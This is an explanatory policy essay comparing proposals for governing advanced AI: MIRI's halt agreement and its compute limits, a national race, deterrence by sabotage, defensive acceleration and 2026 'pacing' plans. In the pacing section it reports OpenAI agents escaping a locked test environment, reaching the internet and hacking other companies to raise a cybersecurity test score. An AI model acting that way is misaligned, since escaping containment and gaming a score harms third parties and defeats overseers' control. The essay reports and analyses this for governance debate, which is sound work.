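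The long-term moratorium could last for years, decades or centuries. As in the later draft treaty, specialised AI would remain legal, and governments would permit more as scientists came to understand AI better. An international project, perhaps modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, might eventually develop advanced AI slowly and under strict safeguards. Meanwhile, governments could lengthen the breakout time, the time a violator would need to build dangerous AI, for instance by dismantling part of the chip supply chain.

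As partial precedents, Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They concede that the technologies restricted in such cases often had only modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to be extremely useful to economies and armies before the point where Barnett and Scher want development to stop, so governments would be giving up much more.

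### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a national project in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War as a precedent, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

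Aschenbrenner fears what a dictator would do with that advantage. Robotic police would never rebel, and AI could examine every citizen for signs of dissent, so the regime might last forever. He also thinks China could catch up by making adequate chips, building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the best algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

He acknowledges the risk of losing control, and argues that a lead makes caution possible. A country two years ahead can spend six months checking its systems, whereas a country two months ahead will feel that it has to rush. He finds a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments alarmed enough to sign one would also realise that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good, and because breaking out of it would be too easy. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered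 other countries help with peaceful technology and backed the rules with its own military power.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a gentler version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would stay ahead by developing AI quickly and denying chips to its adversaries, then share the benefits with countries that joined it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* calls the essay one of the most sophisticated accounts of what it would mean for AI to go well. But Amodei later explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had been describing a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. The essay therefore shows why someone might want to win the race, but gives little reason to think that racing is safe. By 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

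Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a national project could fail:

1. The United States might lose its lead.
2. Terrorists or hostile states might obtain the technology.
3. The race might cause a war.
4. Progress might run into limits of hardware or software.
5. The AI might be misaligned.
6. Even superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence.
7. American leaders might abuse their new power, or be unable to use it.

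They consider misalignment decisive, so they think an American victory would be about as bad as a Chinese one. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, also rejects the strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests.

Aschenbrenner's own standard is now a problem for his plan, because he wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety and Raschka estimates the gap at only three months. Aschenbrenner could reply that a government project with better security would widen the lead. According to the summary of his series, some form of government project would come only by 2027 or 2028. His warning about treaties is harder to answer. MIRI shares his fear of a quick breakout, so its proposals depend heavily on monitoring chips or removing them.

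### The case for light regulation and better defences

Barnett and Scher concede that Light-Touch brings economic benefits quickly, alarms China less than a government race would, and may spread power among more companies. But they suspect that AI would concentrate wealth and power anyway. They also doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will step in once private companies' AI affects weapons and national security. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had satisfactorily explained how the current course could continue without a major risk of extinction.

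Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had offered part of an answer in a 2023 essay, My Techno-Optimism. He regards AI as more dangerous than earlier technologies, but he also fears a single body controlling it. He therefore proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others. His examples include vaccines and cleaner indoor air to stop pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims. If attacks usually fail, a society can let people innovate freely without having to watch everyone.

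Barnett and Scher object that the defences would have to work in every important field, and they expect biological weapons to remain much easier to make than to stop. Threats of retaliation would not make up for missing defences, because they do not deter suicide attackers. Barnett and Scher accept that better defences could prevent some disasters, and that the strategy would be more viable if governments also controlled the supply chains for dangerous technologies. MIRI's 2026 summary is less fair to the idea, because it defines defensive acceleration as developing advanced military weapons, which has little to do with vaccines and secure software.

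In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that if legal liability for AI companies proved too weak, governments could go further and prepare a way to cut the world's industrial-scale computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment. His proposal resembles a temporary off switch, and he distrusts central control, so it is better evidence than anything in the agenda for MIRI's claim that the switch can attract sceptics.

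Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of MIRI's premises. In their 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish an AI's ability from its power to affect the world, which people can limit with ordinary engineering safeguards, audits and restrictions on what a system may do. They want governments to make society more resilient to shocks. They think that keeping AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, and that drastic measures would do great harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

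Barnett and Scher's agenda does not discuss this essay, but it assumes nearly the opposite, that AI will go from roughly human to superhuman ability in less than a decade. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs and growth, but it offers less protection against the disaster MIRI fears, which could begin with a single system in its developer's data centre before any other organisation had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against MIRI therefore rests mainly on their claim that safeguards can contain a very capable system.

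### The case for deterrence by sabotage

The 2025 paper Superintelligence Strategy proposes a different way to restrain the race, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that a great power could not trust a rival's promises, so it would threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let the rival dominate it. It would start with covert action and cyberattacks, and move to physical attacks only if those failed. They conclude that if every power expected this, none would gain by racing.

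In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat is realistic. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily move them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They also want states to talk regularly about what would provoke them, avoid fortifying their data centres and gradually accept inspections.

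In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI tested the proposal against seven standard conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, others must be able to detect the crossing, and everyone must know where the line is. Abecassis thinks a red line at fully automated research fails this test, because it comes very late and companies approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. States would also need inspections to know when to carry out their threat of sabotage, but they would be relying on that threat to obtain the inspections.

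The remaining conditions are that a state is able and willing to carry out the threat, that the damage would outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and that the rival weighs costs and benefits at all. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delay. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, sabotage slowed the United States and China but never stopped them. A rival that expects to win permanent security or lose everything may accept a delay, so the state trying to deter it would have to threaten much wider attacks, which makes war more likely.

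Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to take down the US power grid. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. In their view, critics who warn of escalation are mostly describing dangers that any race to superintelligence would create.

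Their point about ambiguity answers only part of the objection. Everyone would notice an attack that took down the power grid, but a rival might not see a recursion inside a data centre until too late. They are more convincing when they say that states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one.

Other writers question how long such a balance would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper that favours deterrence and cooperation over racing, warns that companies might learn to protect their projects from covert sabotage and cyberattacks. That would leave only the threat of missiles, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher see a related problem in that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough to let foreign governments spy on them and interfere. They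 add that two countries that no longer feared each other might still build superintelligence for profit.

The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red lines back to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which rivals can monitor more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will develop into international verification. Barnett and Scher observe that with enough monitoring and a long enough breakout time, Threat of Sabotage would look much like an off switch.

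### What the ratings leave out

Barnett and Scher based the ratings in their table on their own judgement of general descriptions of the scenarios. They do not attach probabilities to "low", "mid" and "high", or weight the four risks. War and loss of control can both be rated "high", although humanity could recover from most wars but not from extinction. A reader who cares mainly about extinction would prefer Threat of Sabotage to the other two rivals, because it is the only one of the three rated "mid" for loss of control.

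The larger flaw is that the table assumes the halt works but allows for failure in the other futures. A halt by definition ends only when development can safely resume, so its low rating for loss of control follows almost automatically. The National Project's high rating takes into account the chance that the United States builds a misaligned AI. If Barnett and Scher had assumed that the project also achieved its aims, its rating would have been low too.

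A fairer comparison would assess an attempt at a halt, including the chance that it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a halt works, 35% if governments try one and fail, and 30% if they never try. If *p* is the chance of success, the risk of trying is 0.05*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*), which is below 30% whenever *p* is greater than one in six. A halt could then be worth attempting even if it would probably fail. But if a failed attempt drove AI development into secret military projects and raised the risk to 50%, the chance of success would have to exceed four in nine. The agenda doesn't estimate the chance of success or the harm a failed attempt would do, though its conclusion depends on both.

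Barnett and Scher do recognise the problem. An appendix lists the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute, and the most important is that a halt is feasible, both politically and technically. The appendix also helps to locate each rival's disagreement:

- Aschenbrenner doubts that governments would keep to an agreement, and thinks a country with a good lead could solve alignment in time.
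- Buterin is more hopeful about defensive technology.
- Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecast of rapid progress to overwhelming superhuman ability.
- Hendrycks and his co-authors accept most of MIRI's assumptions, including the danger of losing control, but expect threats to restrain governments before agreements do.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney shows how the agenda could have been more explicit by splitting the argument for MAIM into three steps and giving each a probability. He uses the example of an American project that China tries to stop. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.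 Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. The numbers are guesses, but a critic who thinks China would be reluctant to attack data centres on American soil can lower the second one and see how much the result changes.

### Which future late 2026 resembles

MIRI's summary described Light-Touch as similar to the situation in April 2026, and of the four futures it was still the closest match to the situation in December. Companies decided what to train, and developers kept releasing capable open-weight models. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

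Governments had nevertheless become more involved. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In October Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). Several laboratory leaders were also asking governments to help slow development.

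Barnett and Scher predicted that Light-Touch would end as AI became important to national security. These are early signs that it might, but they do not yet show what would replace it. A task force run by an intelligence chief could be the start of a national project, while a channel for reporting incidents is one of the things an off switch would need.

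## What the draft treaty would forbid and who would run it

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a halt agreement of fifteen articles, with notes explaining their choices. Under Article I, every member country would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone on its territory build it. Each member would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement. Members would have to prevent any work that brings superintelligence materially closer.

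The drafters call their numbers guesses. They expect diplomats to renegotiate the text, and probably to split it into several agreements.

### The limits on training

Most of the prohibitions depend on how much computation a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | At the upper limit, about 12 days on 1,000 H100s |
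| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24, gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24 |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | A tenth of the limit for a new model |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The largest runs of late 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training runs grow four- to fivefold each year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of 2026 used at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP, 2,000 times the limit.

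Existing laws have higher thresholds and milder consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those above 10^26. Both laws give developers extra duties, but neither bans training above its threshold. MIRI's strict limit is also the lowest listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements.

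People could go on running any model that existed before the agreement took effect, however large. Governments could hardly prevent this, since anyone can already download the weights of many such models. The post-training limit is meant to stop developers from improving old models very much. DeepSeek, for example, made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, and the gap between the training compute estimates for the two models suggests that this step took more than 10^23 FLOP, which would have been illegal under the draft.

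The draft treaty permits running old models but sets no cut-off date for which models count as old. The drafters had the models of 2025 in mind, but if the agreement took effect today, the permission would cover every model that companies released in 2026. Developers who saw an agreement coming would have a reason to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

### Why MIRI limits computation

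MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but it settled for limits on computation because developers can estimate that before training, and inspectors can check the estimate against the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, also considers such thresholds imperfect but among the best options. However, it defends them as a way to pick out models for further scrutiny, which is a less demanding use than a ban. If a threshold catches a harmless model, scrutiny takes some of its developer's time, while a ban prevents anyone from having the model.

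A FLOP count is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and MIRI acknowledges unsettled questions about how to count the operations. For example, the draft limits each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP but has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Read literally, it would let a developer split a large job into many runs, each just under 10^22 FLOP, and report none of them. MIRI would presumably call this evasion, since the draft restricts research into training methods designed to get around the limits, but the agreement would need an explicit rule.

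Deciding where to set the limits is harder still. Scaling laws can predict some effects of using more computation when algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls its limits a gamble. It is betting that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement begins, and that illegal research would not later reduce the computation needed to 10^22 FLOP, below which developers need no approval.

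MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. One reader answered that superintelligence might need as little as 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in just over a day. Governments could not realistically enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on one.

A low limit also makes enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the limit falls, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden chips, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. MIRI concedes that a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000, but says it gave this little weight.

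The limits were also meant for an agreement that would start within one or two years. One year has passed, and MIRI repeated the same limits in its May 2026 summary. The drafters assume that efficiency triples each year, so a given ability would now take a third of the computation it took a year ago, and MIRI suspected that the true rate was much faster. The limits therefore already leave a smaller safety margin, and negotiations on such an agreement have not begun.

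### How a medical model would get approval

Suppose a hospital group wants to train a model on its patients' scans and records, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. On 64 H100s this would take about nine days. The run is five times the size that requires approval and a twentieth of the size that the draft bans. Because the group has more than 16 H100s, its chips must already be in a declared and monitored facility. The approval procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft would go as follows:

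1. Before training starts, the hospital's government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that administers the agreement. The report contains all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. Staff of the Technical Body examine the data under supervision, while a log records what they open. They can do this at the hospital's facility, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. If the hospital gives them too little access, the Technical Body can refuse the run.
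3. Inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. MIRI expects monitored runs to use methods from before the agreement, so a newer method would be a sign of forbidden research.
4. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the facility, approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes.
5. During training, the Technical Body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages. It can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.
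6. Afterwards, the Technical Body can test the finished model to learn what models of this size can now do, and whether the limits need to change. Other governments may receive a summary of the results, but not the model.

The hospital might qualify for an exception, which the Technical Body can make for activities it considers safe. The drafters give medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations as examples. An exception could mean that runs of this size are normally approved, or even that the Technical Body allows supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP.

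Without an exception, an American hospital would need a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa. The draft sets no deadline for inspectors and does not limit their reasons for refusing. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It treated a run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could ask for more time.

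The earlier agency would also have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under the November draft, the Technical Body would share that information with the US and Chinese governments. This would give each government better evidence that the other is keeping its promises, but companies would have to trust a rival government with information about their work.

### The research ban

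To keep better methods from eroding the limits, Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or greatly reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered sites outside the monitored facilities, or for evading the limits
- improvements in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

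The Technical Body would divide this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under review, and "banned" work. Member countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or help anyone else do it. Scher and colleagues made this list of prohibited activities long so that nobody could escape the ban by spreading a project across borders, for example by having a company in one country hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

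The draft treaty would restrict chip research mainly to keep inspections effective. New manufacturing methods could produce chips that nobody tracks, and a cluster of more efficient chips would use less power and be easier to hide.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The earlier draft was broader, covering any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version covers only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues hope it will have a negligible effect on fields outside AI.

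The narrower rule would do less damage to ordinary science, but it is harder to apply. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a particular application. They could hardly have known it would become the basis of general-purpose AI, and neither could a committee reviewing their work. When a reader asked how to define the banned research, a member of MIRI's team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

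### Two governments in charge

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, approve inspections of suspected sites, and appoint the Director-General, who would head the Technical Body. It could make decisions only by consensus, so the existing rules would stay in place if the two governments disagreed. Either government could also veto decisions by the Technical Body. The Council could admit other countries, but MIRI wrote in May 2026 that the first two members might remain the only ones.

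Because AI can change faster than governments negotiate, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. For example, if the Technical Body learned that someone had found a way to train a dangerous model with 10^23 FLOP, the Director-General could lower the limit the same day, but either government could restore the old limit a month later by withholding its approval.

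Scher and colleagues say the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. However, it makes the rules equally hard to tighten. If the research ban doesn't fully stop methods from improving, a fixed limit becomes more permissive every year, so a deadlocked Council would in effect loosen it.

Other members would have little influence. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it, so two governments could change the rules without the other members' consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a model for the draft, gives its members much more protection, because an amendment needs a majority of all members and binds only the countries that ratify it.

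MIRI's earlier plans gave other countries a larger role. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. In the book's draft, every country had one vote in a conference that set policy, and a council of fifteen decided most matters by majority. That council could have ordered an inspection in the United States or China over the government's objection, whereas the November draft lets either country veto inspections of its own sites.

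The revision makes the agreement easier for the two most important countries to accept. It gives other countries less reason to join, though members could keep using AI chips and non-members could not buy them. The two Council members would pay for the regular budget, which the earlier draft divided among all countries.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect the two governments to sign all this at once. An appendix describes one way they might work up to it, which the drafters call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It has six stages:

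1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and they begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs. Once a year they exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering what the systems can do and which data centres run them, but not their weights or algorithms.
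3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and on other dangers, such as misuse and the concentration of power.
6. Once it has solved these problems, it builds superintelligence safely.

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage, although an incident channel requires much less trust than advance notice of training runs.

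Gradual progress of this kind is more plausible than a sudden ban, but MIRI chose its training limits for an agreement one or two years away. The drafters note that the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. If efficiency tripled annually for nine years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what required almost 2 × 10^28 FLOP at the start, which is far more than any run used in 2025. MIRI thinks that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could make governments act faster. Otherwise, they would have to set much lower limits by the time they reached the fourth stage.

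### What arms control can and cannot show

The drafters support nearly every article with examples from earlier treaties and laws. As a precedent for a numerical limit, they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons. They cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, to show that states sometimes accept limits below what they already have.

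For the research ban, they point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments. In a follow-up post, Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and gives examples of former enemies that united against an urgent common threat.

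Taiwan manufactures most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to its joining the treaty as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The comparison is weaker for the Executive Council, which they say emulates the NPT's Board of Governors. That board actually belongs to the IAEA, and its 35 members can outvote any one of them, while the proposed Council has two members who can block each other. The American–Soviet missile treaties, under which each side checked the other, are a better parallel.

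Scher and colleagues warn that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work for AI. Several of their examples had disappointing results. Japan left the naval treaty in 1936 and built larger battleships. The drafters mention that the United States treated encryption as a controlled military technology until 1996, but people were already sharing strong encryption software over the internet in 1991, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to contain algorithms.

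The NPT has done better. It has 191 parties, and probably fewer countries have nuclear weapons than would without it. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested a bomb. The world has so far survived those exceptions. The drafters compare the danger from a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their own standard an agreement with as many exceptions as the NPT would have failed.

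## The rival proposal to slow down without stopping

MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs before anyone knows which of them are dangerous. During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies proposed a milder approach they call pacing. Companies would keep training stronger models, but more slowly, and would hold a model back if their safeguards were not ready for it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes this as "flattening the curve" of AI progress. He considers a full pause a blunder, because development would later resume from a worse position. He also complains that nobody has defined how pacing would work, so supporters and opponents are often arguing about different things.

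### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The statement says that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

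The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. MIRI makes much the same case for an off switch. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Sutskever added in a personal comment that pacing AI development works only if countries do it together.

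A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

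### Amodei's case for pacing and against a pause

That incident was one of two reasons Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he called for a slowdown in September. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could hijack computers across the whole internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

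Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if pacing delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two and they used the time for alignment.

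This is a good argument for waiting until 2026 to slow down, but a weaker argument against stopping now. MIRI's draft would let researchers keep the models they already have, so they could continue studying them during a halt. Amodei could reply that the next generation of models will have failures that nobody can study in current ones. That would be fair, but it would also support MIRI's fear that lessons from today's models will not carry over to superintelligence.

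In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for frontier companies. Its main provisions are:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
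- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- A company with a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

Amodei still regards a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI denies that anyone can build it safely with present methods, so the two sides disagree about the risk as well as about a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk very small.

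Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

### How much time the plan would gain

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of Amodei's provisions but thinks they would gain too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he gives median estimates from the group's model of AI progress:

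| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. He thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain. Still, a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, so most of that time would have to come from longer waits or government orders blocking models.

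Raschka puts the American lead at only about three months, so a longer delay is hard to reconcile with keeping it. Amodei would tighten chip export controls to slow China down and also seek an agreement with it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would require China's cooperation. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He suggests MIRI's treaty as one model for this. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

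### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

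OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress towards such limits: perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came at position *i*. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

The part inside the brackets is the model's average error, called its loss. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

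Better pretraining methods loosen MIRI's limit on FLOP, but they would not loosen a limit on perplexity, because they lower perplexity and so bring a developer closer to the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because developers could game it and because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. He also argues that a limit on pretraining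 would encourage developers to get more from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

The measure can miss large gains in capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so a limit would restrain companies more today.

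In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A highly capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and his co-authors worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very fast once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, but would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining methods. That would bring it closer to MIRI's treaty, which restricts such research for a similar reason.

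Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's chart, which was that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given number of FLOP either, so MIRI sets its FLOP limit far below the current frontier. OpenAI would instead start near the frontier and raise the limit in steps.

### Pacing and a halt compared

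| | Pacing | Halt under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence that a model's abilities have outrun the safeguards | The size of a training run, fixed in advance |
| Scope | Frontier companies, with most research continuing | Everyone in member countries, including researchers working on better training methods |
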